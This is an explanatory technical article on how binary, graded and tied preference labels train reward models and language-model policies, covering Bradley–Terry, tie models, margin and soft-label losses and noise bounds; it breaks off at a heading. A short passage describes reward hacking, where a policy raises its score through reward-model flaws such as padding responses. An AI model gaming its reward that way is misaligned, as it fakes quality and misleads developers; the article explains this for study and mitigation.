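# Graded, tied and binary preference labels in training reward models and language model policies

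## How preference labels become training signals

A preference label is a judgment about two responses to the same prompt. A binary label, the simplest kind, records only which response is better. A graded label also records the degree, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and a tie records that the two are equally good. AI developers collect large numbers of these labels and use them to train language models to write responses that people prefer. Most of that training uses binary labels or graded labels that developers have converted to binary.

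The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well.

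### One pair of responses, three kinds of label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. Response A explains in four sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B also gets the physics right, but it is three paragraphs long and includes a digression about sunsets. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads both.

If the form allows only a binary label, an annotator who likes A's brevity but sees nothing wrong with B marks A as better. A seven-point scale also records how strong the preference is. It runs from −3 (A is much better) through 0 to +3 (B is much better), so the same annotator would pick −1. Another annotator might feel that B's extra detail makes up for its length and pick 0, a tie.

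Datasets sometimes record a tie when annotators held opposite preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* with labels on the seven-point scale, but their annotators could not choose 0, the label for equal responses, and picked from three degrees of preference on each side. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average. The result is 0 only when two of the three remaining annotators found one response slightly better and the third found the other slightly better.

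### From the label to the reward

To turn labels into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the reward model's score of response A to prompt x, and d for the reward difference:

d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. At d = 0 the model gives A an even chance, at d = 1 a 73% chance, and at d = 3 a 95% chance. When the annotator prefers A, the training loss for the pair is

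−log σ(d)

which is 0.69 at d = 0, 0.31 at d = 1 and 0.05 at d = 3. Training adjusts the reward model to bring this number down across all the pairs. The loss never quite reaches zero, so a binary label always favours a larger d, however large d already is.

Each predicted probability depends only on d, the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately. If an answer about the sky scores 2 and an answer about taxes scores 5, the scores do not show that the tax answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

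A tie does not fit this loss, since neither response won. The simplest repair is to replace the certain win with a soft label, a target probability between 0 and 1. For a tie the target is 0.5, the half-label, and the loss becomes

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = 0. Suppose the reward model currently has d = 1 for the two answers about the sky. The table gives the slope of the loss at that point, which sets how strongly a training step moves d and in which direction.

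| Label on the pair | What the developer does with it | Push on d at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Uses it as it stands | Up, 0.27 |
| A is slightly better | Reduces it to "A is better" | Up, 0.27 |
| A is much better | Reduces it to "A is better" | Up, 0.27 |
| Tie | Discards the pair | None |
| Tie | Trains on the half-label | Down, 0.23 |

The half-label dates back to the start of the modern form of the method, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017). The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. A person could prefer either clip, mark the two as equally good, or report being unable to compare them. The researchers split the training target evenly between equal clips and excluded incomparable ones. In some Atari games, both clips often earned no points, so a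 simulated annotator that knew the true score returned many ties. According to a footnote, ties still provide significant information "as long as they are not too common", but it gives no figure for how much.

Binary labels carry information about the strength of a preference, but only in aggregate. If 95 of 100 annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at d = 2.9; if only 60 do, it is lowest at d = 0.4. Developers don't collect a hundred labels for every pair, so they rely on the reward model to learn the same pattern from many similar pairs. Inferring strength from agreement also assumes that annotators agree more when their preferences are stronger, which isn't always true. If two responses are identical except for one typo, everyone may prefer the clean one, but only slightly. Binary labels would then train the reward model to assign a large reward difference, while graded labels would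 indicate a small one.

### From the reward to the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers let the policy write new responses, score them, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They rarely let it chase the score freely. The usual objective, which Cohere writes out in *Command A* (2025), its report on a language model for businesses, is to maximise the average of

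r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. To compute it, take responses from the current policy and average log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the log of how much more likely each one has become. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference would seldom have written. The constant β sets the price of moving.

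The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), known as DPO, skips the reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because A and B answer the same prompt, the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving

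d = β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)]

DPO puts this d into the same loss, −log σ(d), and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Meta set β to 0.1 for its Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). At that setting, d reaches 1 once the policy has raised the odds of A over B about 22,000-fold relative to the reference. A small change at each token is enough to produce this increase, because responses in Meta's preference data averaged 284 tokens (words or pieces of words).

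Training with a separate reward model and training with DPO can both lose information about how strongly one response was preferred over another. A reward model may preserve some of this information in the size of its score differences, which then affect the policy's training. DPO has no such intermediate step and, as Lambert points out, gives every pair equal weight, whether the preference was narrow or clear.

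### Two ways training goes wrong

Overfitting occurs when a model learns patterns in its training pairs that do not hold for new pairs. The usual symptom is a much lower loss on the training pairs than on pairs the developers held back. Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction 1/e of their data, about 37%, and adjusted their training to keep the held-back loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Reward models for language are prone to overfitting. Cohere's *Command A* reports that performance collapsed when a reward model was trained on the same data a second time, and Lambert writes that the most common practice is to train for a single pass.

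Reward hacking happens a stage later, when the policy raises its measured reward through flaws in the reward model without becoming better. If annotators happened to pick the longer response more often than not, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its reward by padding. Not every odd change during training is reward hacking. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses lengthened rapidly but does not class this as reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the model's written reasoning and the reward model judged only the final answer.

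Overfitting can contribute to reward hacking, since the policy can exploit quirks that the reward model has memorised. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit such flaws, but it does not remove them. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, and found that this prevented it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

### What developers do with degrees and ties

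According to Lambert, the most common practice with graded labels is to keep only which response was preferred and discard how strongly. In its early work, for example, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale with no midpoint and trained the reward model on the binary result.

Meta's Llama models are the best-documented case. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose among four degrees of preference, the lowest being "negligibly better / unsure", and Meta used the degree to set the margin by which the preferred response had to outscore the other. For Llama 3, Meta again collected four degrees: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used only pairs with one of the top two labels to train the reward model and to run DPO, and discarded the rest because the responses were too similar. Lambert notes that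 Meta also removed the margin after seeing its benefit shrink with scale. "Significantly better" and "better" therefore had the same effect, and the two answers about the sky, labeled "slightly better", would have been discarded. Filtering by degree in this way removes most of the pairs that could teach a reward model when two responses are nearly equal.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, gives a reason for such filtering. Ten people repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

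Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 show no settled practice for handling graded and tied labels. Wang and colleagues kept the degrees of preference in their reward model's loss but left out every pair labeled 0. For *Command A*, Cohere used soft labels in the second stage of reward model training, on about 350,000 high-quality pairs, and derived some of those labels from the strength of human preferences. Its most trusted pairs had a target of 0.999 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. But Cohere excluded ties when it built preference pairs for instruction following, which also went into the reward model.

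NVIDIA has moved part of its work to generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning about two responses before grading them. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. During training, its reward fell in proportion to the distance between its figures and the human ones, so it was penalized for mistaking a slight preference for a strong one even when it favored the right response. If both responses got the same helpfulness score, the ranking broke the tie. For example, with two scores of 4 and a ranking of 3, which slightly favors the first response, the rewards became 4.5 and 3.5. A six-point ranking has no midpoint, so two equally helpful responses always received different rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this kind of reward model. In October 2026 NVIDIA changed the method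 again for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where the policy's responses are compared with a fixed response from another model and the reward is an average of scores on separate criteria.

Apple trained the reward model in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) on preferences between responses. To limit overfitting, it also used grades that people gave to single responses.

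Researchers outside these product teams often drop ties too. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to learn the strength of preferences, but its experiments on the human-labelled MultiPref dataset ignore ties, which are 26% of the annotations, in both training and testing. Other projects never collect ties. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators had to choose one of two research reports. At least three people judged each pair, and a majority vote decided the label. Annotators could state their confidence on a three-point scale, but the researchers used it only to decide which pairs to review again.

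Whether discarding degrees of preference and ties is wasteful depends on how much they add to what a reward model or policy can already learn from binary labels. If they do add something, they may only improve predictions of what annotators prefer, or they may also make the trained model harder to exploit.

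## Loss functions for ties and degrees of preference

A loss function affects training only through its slope with respect to the reward difference d for each labeled pair. Training settles where the slopes from all the pairs cancel out. Two losses that both use ties, or both use degrees of preference, can therefore produce different models. The same formulas apply to reward models and to DPO, where d is computed from the policy's own probabilities.

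### Three treatments of a tie

The half-label counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls a straightforward approach. The slope of its loss is

σ(d) − ½

At d = 2, σ(d) is 0.88, so the gradient of the loss with respect to d is 0.38, and gradient descent moves d back towards zero. The gradient's magnitude never exceeds ½, however far apart the two scores are. The half-label changes the training target, but the Bradley–Terry model still has only two outcomes and gives a tie no probability.

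According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Glenn and David added a threshold to an older comparison model in 1960 to allow ties as a third outcome, and Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967.

Rao and Kupper began with how a judge perceives a difference. One way to read the Bradley–Terry model is that an annotator perceives d plus some random noise, and picks A if the total is above zero. With noise that follows a logistic distribution, A wins with probability σ(d). Rao and Kupper supposed that people cannot detect very small differences. In their model, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) sets it out, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold. Call the threshold α. A now wins only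 if the perceived difference is above α, and B wins only if it is below −α:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α), where ν = e^α

The third line is what remains after subtracting the first two from 1. The tie parameter ν is 1 when there are no ties and grows as ties become more common. Training on a tie means minimizing −log P(tie), which pulls d towards zero with a force of

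σ(α + d) − σ(α − d)

With ν = 3, α is 1.10. At d = 2 the force is 0.96 − 0.29 = 0.67.

Davidson's model of 1970 rests on a rule about choice instead of a limit on perception. Luce's choice axiom implies that the odds of A beating B should equal the ratio of their strengths, which is e^d when strength is the exponential of the reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. At d = 2 and ν = 3, A wins 71% of the time and B wins 4%, so the odds are about 16 to 1, when the axiom calls for 7.4 to 1. Davidson kept the odds at e^d and added one requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The result, in the notation of Chen and colleagues, is

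P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

Other papers use a single symbol for the tie weight 2ν. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, call it δ and note that two equally strong items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ).

Chen and colleagues chose ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson because both settings make equal items tie half the time. At ν = 1 Davidson's formulas become much simpler. P(A wins) is σ(d/2)², and P(tie) is 2 · σ(d/2) · σ(−d/2). It is as if the annotator made two independent judgments, each at half the true difference, and declared a tie when they came out on opposite sides. The pull on a tied pair is then

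σ(d/2) − ½

which is the half-label's force at half the distance. At d = 2 it is 0.23.

| Treatment of a tie | A wins, d = 2 | Tie, d = 2 | B wins, d = 2 | Pull at d = 1 | Pull at d = 2 | Pull at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-label | 88% | – | 12% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 53% | 39% | 7% | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

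Rao–Kupper and Davidson differ because the probability of a tie falls faster under Rao–Kupper as the responses' scores move apart. Both models give a tie a 50% probability at d = 0, but at d = 2 the probability is 25% under Rao–Kupper and 39% under Davidson. A tie is therefore stronger evidence against the current scores under Rao–Kupper and changes them more. For very large d, the tie probability falls in proportion to e^(−d) under Rao–Kupper and e^(−d/2) under Davidson, so the size of the tie loss's gradient with respect to d levels off at 1 and ½, respectively.

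The half-label loss is closely related to the Rao–Kupper loss, which is −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) apart from a constant. Both have two terms, but the half-label loss weights each by one half. If α were zero, the Rao–Kupper pull would be exactly double the half-label's, or 0.76 at d = 2. The threshold α reduces it to 0.67.

Both tie models also change how training treats wins. If an annotator prefers A and d is already 2, the ordinary loss pushes d up with a force of 0.12, compared with 0.29 under Rao–Kupper and 0.27 under Davidson. The force is larger in the tie models because a win now has two alternatives, a loss and a tie. For Rao–Kupper, the win loss, −log σ(d − α), is the ordinary loss with a fixed amount subtracted from d. Training with either model thus draws tied responses together and drives the others further apart, whereas adding half-labels to the ordinary loss only draws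 tied responses together.

### When annotators have to break ties

Most preference datasets have no tie option, so an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a response. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) worked out how these forced choices affect the learned rewards. They assume that people perceive ties as the Rao–Kupper model describes, that annotators forced to break a tie choose each response with probability ½, and that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model is then trained on unlimited data labelled this way.

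Half of the ties now appear as wins for A. The reward model therefore learns a difference d̂ for which

σ(d̂) = P(A wins) + ½ P(tie)

Substituting the Rao–Kupper probabilities and solving for d̂ gives their theorem:

d̂ = d + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²) e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν e^(−d)) ]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned difference is too small. With ν = 3 and a true difference of 2, A wins outright 71.1% of the time and ties 24.6% of the time. Adding half of the ties to A's wins gives 83.4%, which corresponds to a learned difference of 1.61.

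The shrinkage cannot exceed log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 at ν = 3. Small differences shrink the most in proportion. A true difference of 0.5 shrinks by a quarter, to 0.38, while a difference of 5 shrinks by a tenth, to 4.50. Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that small differences are common, citing an earlier project that trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data. For 83.6% of the pairs, the difference averaged over the ten models was between −0.6 and 2.94. In one pair with an average difference of 0.003, a user wanted help planning a running routine, and both responses only asked what kind of running or program the user had in mind.

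The half-label produces the same shrinkage. Training on the target 0.5 has the same expected loss as training on a fair coin flip between A and B, so with enough data both lead to d̂ = 1.61. The half-label removes the noise of the coin flips. Developers commonly discard ties, which causes an error in the other direction if Rao and Kupper were right about perception. Among the untied judgments, A wins by 16 to 1, which corresponds to a difference of 2.80.

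Davidson's model leads to different conclusions from the same data. The table shows what a model trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss learns from unlimited data when the true difference is 2.

| How people produce ties | Ties broken at random | Ties trained on half-labels | Ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

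If ties follow Davidson's model, discarding them does not distort the learned difference, because the odds among clear wins stay at e^d. Breaking ties at random or using half-labels cuts every difference exactly in half, but a developer can still get the same trained policy by halving β, the penalty weight for moving away from the reference policy. Under Rao–Kupper, the shrinkage is uneven, so no change to β fully reverses it, though a larger true difference still gives a larger learned one.

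The theorem also assumes that people who would have called a tie choose at random when forced to pick. They may instead have a slight preference that is usually correct. If they chose the better response 60% of the time, a true difference of 2 would be estimated as 1.80, compared with 1.61 under random choice.

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose to correct existing datasets by building the bias term into the loss as an offset. For training to reach d = 2 when the labels only support 1.61, the loss has to be computed with d − 0.39 in place of d. The correction is therefore a version of the required margin, which Meta had introduced to make use of degrees of preference.

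### Four losses for degrees of preference

Suppose a reward model has d = 1 for a pair, and an annotator has marked response A as much better. If that label is reduced to a binary one, the loss is 0.31 and the push is 0.27, the same as for "slightly better". Each of the following losses treats the two degrees differently.

**Required margin.** The loss subtracts a fixed amount m from the reward difference:

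−log σ(d − m)

Meta used this loss for Llama 2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 3, 2, 1 and 0 as one of the sets of margins Meta tried, from the strongest degree of preference to the weakest. With m = 3, the pair at d = 1 is 2 short of its margin, so the loss is 2.13 and the push is σ(m − d) = 0.88.

*APLOT* (2025) analyzes this slope in general: the push is strong while d is below the margin and gradually fades once d has passed it. At d = 3, exactly on the margin, the push is still 0.50. A margin therefore delays the point at which the push becomes weak, but the push never reaches zero. *Llama 2* reports one consequence, that the margin led the reward model to assign more extreme scores, which split into two groups. A larger margin strengthened this effect.

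Developers choose the margins by hand. Lambert describes a variant for datasets where people rate each response separately. The margin is the difference between the two ratings, so if A got a 5 and B a 2, the margin is 3. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the default margin is the number assigned to the degree of preference times a fixed coefficient. The units need care because a margin is on the same scale as d, and that scale varies by method. In DPO with β = 0.1, a difference of 3 means that the policy has raised the odds of A over B by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion.

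**Scaled loss.** A developer can instead leave d alone and multiply the whole loss by a weight w:

−w · log σ(d)

Afsharrad and colleagues trace this version, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, to the predecessor of the HelpSteer3 dataset. It has the same effect as including each "much better" pair three times in the training data. At d = 1 the loss on such a pair is 0.94 and the push is 3 × 0.27 = 0.81, close to that of the required margin. At d = 4, however, the push is only 0.05, while that of the required-margin loss is still 0.27. LambdaRank, a method used in search engines, weights pairs in a related way, by how much swapping the two documents would affect the quality of the ranked list.

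**Soft label.** The third option turns each degree into a target probability p:

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The loss's push on the reward difference d is p − σ(d), which is zero when the predicted probability σ(d) equals the target p. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the loss is lowest at this point. The reward difference there is log(p / (1 − p)).

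Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for four degrees of preference. The loss is lowest at differences of d = 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, respectively. At d = 1, the "much better" pair has a loss of 0.36 and a push of 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22. Above d = 2.94, the push is negative and reduces d. Cohere uses a target of 0.999 for its most trusted pairs, which puts the lowest loss at d = 6.9. The half-label is the case p = 0.5, where the loss is lowest at d = 0.

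A soft label never pushes d up harder than a binary label does. At d = 1, the "much better" pair gets a weaker push than it would with a binary label. Soft labels thus convey the strength of a preference by reducing the upward push on weaker pairs, while required margins and weights increase it on stronger ones.

**Ordinal regression.** This is the method that Afsharrad and colleagues propose. It extends the Rao–Kupper model from three outcomes to as many as the annotation form allows. The annotator again perceives d plus logistic noise, and a series of thresholds ζ divides the possible values into bands, one for each grade. With seven grades there are six thresholds. For a grade k on A's side,

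P(grade k) = σ(ζₖ₊₁ − d) − σ(ζₖ − d)

and the loss is −log P(grade k). The band for ties lies between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁. With only those two thresholds, placed at −α and α, the formulas are exactly Rao and Kupper's.

The model learns the thresholds, but this example puts them at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. At d = 1 the most likely grade is "slightly better", at 24%, followed by "better" and a tie at about 20% each. The example pair is labelled "much better", which has a probability of 18%, so its loss is 1.70. The gradient of that loss with respect to d has a magnitude of 0.82.

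The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(d − ζ₃). This is the required-margin loss with a learned margin, and like every required-margin loss, it keeps falling as d grows. The loss for each middle grade is instead lowest halfway between its two thresholds, at d = 1.0 for "slightly better" and d = 2.0 for "better". Meta's required margin of 1 for "slightly better" treats the label as "at least slightly better", so even a very large reward difference fits it.

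| Loss and its settings for "slightly" and "much" better | Push at d = 1, "slightly" | Push at d = 1, "much" | Push at d = 4, "much" | Stopping point, "slightly" | Stopping point, "much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 | None | None |
| Required margin (1 and 3) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 | None | None |
| Scaled (1 and 3) | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.05 | None | None |
| Soft label (0.75 and 0.95) | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
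| Ordinal regression (thresholds as above) | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 | None |

The stopping points apply to a single pair. A reward model scores many pairs with the same parameters, so conflicting labels can stop d from growing even under a loss that has no stopping point.

The losses also differ in how they handle conflicting labels, which the table does not show. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators find A slightly better, and the other 40 find B much better. With binary labels, the loss is lowest at d = 0.41, in favor of A. The required-margin loss has almost the same minimum, d = 0.40, because a pair far short of its margin contributes a gradient of magnitude close to 1 regardless of its degree, so the majority still determines which response is favored. The other three losses favor B, with minima at d = −0.12 for the soft-label loss, −0.44 for ordinal regression, and −0.69 for the scaled loss,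 which counts the 40 strong preferences as 120 votes. The choice of loss for graded labels therefore affects how much a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

### Learned thresholds and why they need a penalty

With ordinal regression, a developer can learn how much better "much better" is from the data instead of deciding in advance. Afsharrad and colleagues train the thresholds between preference levels together with the reward model. They keep the thresholds in order by writing each one as the previous threshold plus the exponential of a free parameter, since an exponential is always positive. They also test a symmetric version, in which the threshold for "A is slightly better" mirrors the one for "B is slightly better", reducing the number of thresholds from six to three.

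Symmetry is a natural assumption if the order in which people see two responses doesn't influence them, but order effects would violate it. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* discusses a 1977 extension of Davidson's model that gives a bonus to whichever item comes first. Ties are then most likely when the second item is better than the first by the amount of the bonus.

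Learning the thresholds creates a problem that fixed margins do not have. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in its correct band, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite rewards and thresholds minimize it.

For example, suppose a pair labeled "slightly better" has d = 1, in the middle of a band from 0.5 to 1.5. The noise in the annotator's perception is large compared with the band, so the correct grade has a probability of only 24% and the loss is 1.41. Doubling d and the band's limits raises the probability to 46% and lowers the loss to 0.77. Multiplying the original numbers by ten raises the probability to 99% and lowers the loss to 0.01. The ranking of the responses stays the same, and the loss falls only because the model has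 made the noise small compared with the bands.

The theorem applies when the model fits every training pair. For a pair in the wrong band, the penalty grows in proportion to the multiplier, which discourages the expansion. Contradictory labels would therefore limit the expansion, but a large reward model that makes several passes over its data can come close to a perfect fit. The ordinary binary loss has the same weakness, because once every pair is in the right order, multiplying all scores by ten lowers the loss.

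The remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Because the rewards have to match the thresholds, keeping the thresholds small also limits the scale of the rewards. This works directly for the middle grades, whose bands are bounded at both ends. For the top grade, the loss still falls as d rises, even with the thresholds fixed, so the penalty alone does not guarantee a finite solution for that grade.

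The penalty kept thresholds and rewards from growing without limit when Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3. They set λ to 0, 0.1 and 1. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the thresholds grew throughout training, the outer ones fastest, and the rewards of preferred and rejected responses kept moving apart. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they settled later, after staying level for periods and then shifting quickly to new values. The reward model was unstable during these shifts, and the researchers excluded versions saved during them when choosing models to evaluate. In both penalized runs, rewards stayed within a few points of zero.

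The inner thresholds, which separate ties from slight preferences, settled sooner than the outer ones. The researchers also describe an alternative, the all-threshold loss, which sums a separate penalty for each threshold. It reacts more strongly to large errors. In the example with d = 1 and the label "much better", its push is 2.1, compared with 0.82 for the loss based on probabilities.

### Whether a loss needs a model of how people grade

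Afsharrad and colleagues argue that losses using required margins, weights or soft labels are not based on a model of how a person arrives at a grade, so developers can't tell what a margin of 2 assumes about annotators or whether it suits a given dataset. They also object that developers have to set the numbers by hand and reset them whenever the scale changes.

The first criticism is too strong, though it applies to some of the losses more than others. A loss with a required margin m can be interpreted as modelling the probability that the perceived difference was at least m, but it sets no upper limit on that difference for the weaker grades. In the scaled loss, a weight of 3 assumes that one person saying "much better" provides as much evidence as three independent people saying "slightly better". Nobody appears to have argued that annotators behave this way.

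*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit model for soft labels. It starts from the share of the whole population that prefers A and treats each annotator as a random draw from that population. It assumes only that the average label equals this share, whatever scale the annotators use. If 80% of people prefer A and the form offers "better", "same" and "worse", with values 1, 0.5 and 0, then 60% of annotators might answer "better" and 40% "same", which averages 0.8. This extends an assumption that binary training already makes. It also changes how to interpret the shrinkage in Liu, Ge and Zhu's theorem. If d is meant to reproduce the share of people who would pick A when forced to choose, 1.61 is correct and 2 is too large.

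To make the assumption hold, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response, but this changes the question annotators answer. When two responses differ only by a typo, an annotator who follows this instruction should give the clean one the strongest available grade, because nearly 100% of people would choose it. If annotators instead use the words in their ordinary sense, they will say "slightly better", and the average label will be far below the true share. The soft-label model describes how widely people share a preference, while ordinal regression describes how large they perceive the difference to be. These differ for some pairs, so a developer has to decide which one the reward should measure.

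Liu, Pan and colleagues also object to the Rao–Kupper model itself, and their main argument applies equally to Davidson's. They say a reward model "need not exactly predict the probability of a tie", because its purpose is to guide a policy, which receives only scores. Predicting that probability is useful in football, where a draw has its own consequences, but in a reward model the tie parameter is an extra number to tune for no benefit. They add that a version for five grades would be much more complicated, with three such parameters.

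The last point has not held up. Ordinal regression extends Rao–Kupper to more grades. A symmetric version for five grades needs two thresholds, and the model can learn both during training. Chen and colleagues did not tune the tie parameter and used the values 3 and 1 throughout. But learning the thresholds has not removed the need for tuning. Afsharrad and colleagues found that the best penalty λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and the dataset. Soft labels also require choosing numbers. Liu, Pan and colleagues use 0.75 for "slightly better" in their proposed instructions and 0.8 in their experiments.

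Their main argument is right about what happens after training, when nothing uses the tie probability, but during training the tie model affects the scores that the policy will receive. If people perceive ties as Rao and Kupper assumed, a reward model with the tie parameter learns a score difference of 2 from the same labels that give 1.61 with the half-label. With β = 1, the best policy would raise the odds of the better response 7.4-fold with the tie parameter and 5-fold with the half-label. Developers tune β anyway, which corrects most of this gap and leaves only the uneven part of the shrinkage. That unevenness is a weak reason to add a parameter when a dataset has few ties, but it grows with ν, so the reason becomes stronger as ties become more common.

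## What statistical theory says a richer label is worth

A graded label or a tie can be worth more than a binary label for two reasons. It may be less noisy, so a developer needs fewer labels to learn the same thing. Or it may contain information that no number of binary labels would provide.

### Finer grades as less noisy votes

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that richer labels are less noisy. They assume, as in their soft-label model, that labels on any scale average to p, the share of people who prefer response A. They call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

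Suppose 80% of people prefer A. For each of four scales, the table shows the labels that average 0.8 with the lowest variance, which is the average squared distance between a label and 0.8.

| Values on the scale | Labels for the pair | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 from 80% of annotators, 0 from 20% | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 from 80%, 1 from 20% | 0.01 |
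| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 from everyone | 0 |

Averaging n labels divides the variance by n, so one three-level label estimates p as well as 2.7 binary labels. These figures are best cases, because a finer scale reduces noise only if annotators use its intermediate levels. The assumption fixes only the average label, so annotators with a five-level form could satisfy it while using only the two ends of the scale. The variance would then be 0.16, the same as for binary labels.

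### From less noise to a smaller error bound

The proof relies on one label being an averaged version of another. If a coin flip settles every tie in the three-level labels for the 80% pair, half of the ties become wins for A, and A wins 60% + 20% = 80% of the time, exactly as with binary labels. The binary label is therefore the three-level label with extra noise. The same method works for any scale that satisfies the assumption. For example, a label of 0.75 becomes a 1 with probability 0.75 and a 0 otherwise.

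The theory guarantees that any richer scale does at least as well as a binary one, but not that five grades do better than three. If people use only the ends of a five-level scale, its labels are noisier than those from a three-level scale with many ties.

Liu, Pan and colleagues then connect noise to overfitting through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A coin flip for each of n labeled pairs determines whether that pair's loss is added to or subtracted from a total. The complexity is the largest total that any reward model in the class can reach, divided by n and averaged over many coin flips and datasets. If it is high, some model in the class can match its losses to the coin flips, and it could match accidental patterns in the labels just as easily.

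A single pair is enough to show how the label affects complexity, which in this case is half the difference between the largest and smallest losses the reward model can produce. Suppose the model can choose any d between −3 and 3. A binary label allows losses from 0.05 to 3.05, for a complexity of 1.50, while a half-label allows losses from 0.69 to 1.55, for a complexity of 0.43. On the 80% pair, the complexity averages 1.07 with a mix of 60% wins and 40% ties, and is 0.97 with a label of exactly 0.8.

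The general proof has two steps. First, the soft-label loss is linear in the label, so for any set of coin flips, the maximum over all models is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. Second, by Jensen's inequality, replacing the inputs of a convex function with their averages cannot raise its average output. The complexity with averaged labels is therefore never higher than with binary ones. The result also covers DPO, which uses the same loss.

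A standard theorem turns this into a limit on error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

loss on new pairs ≤ loss on training pairs + 2 × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / n)

### Where the argument can fail

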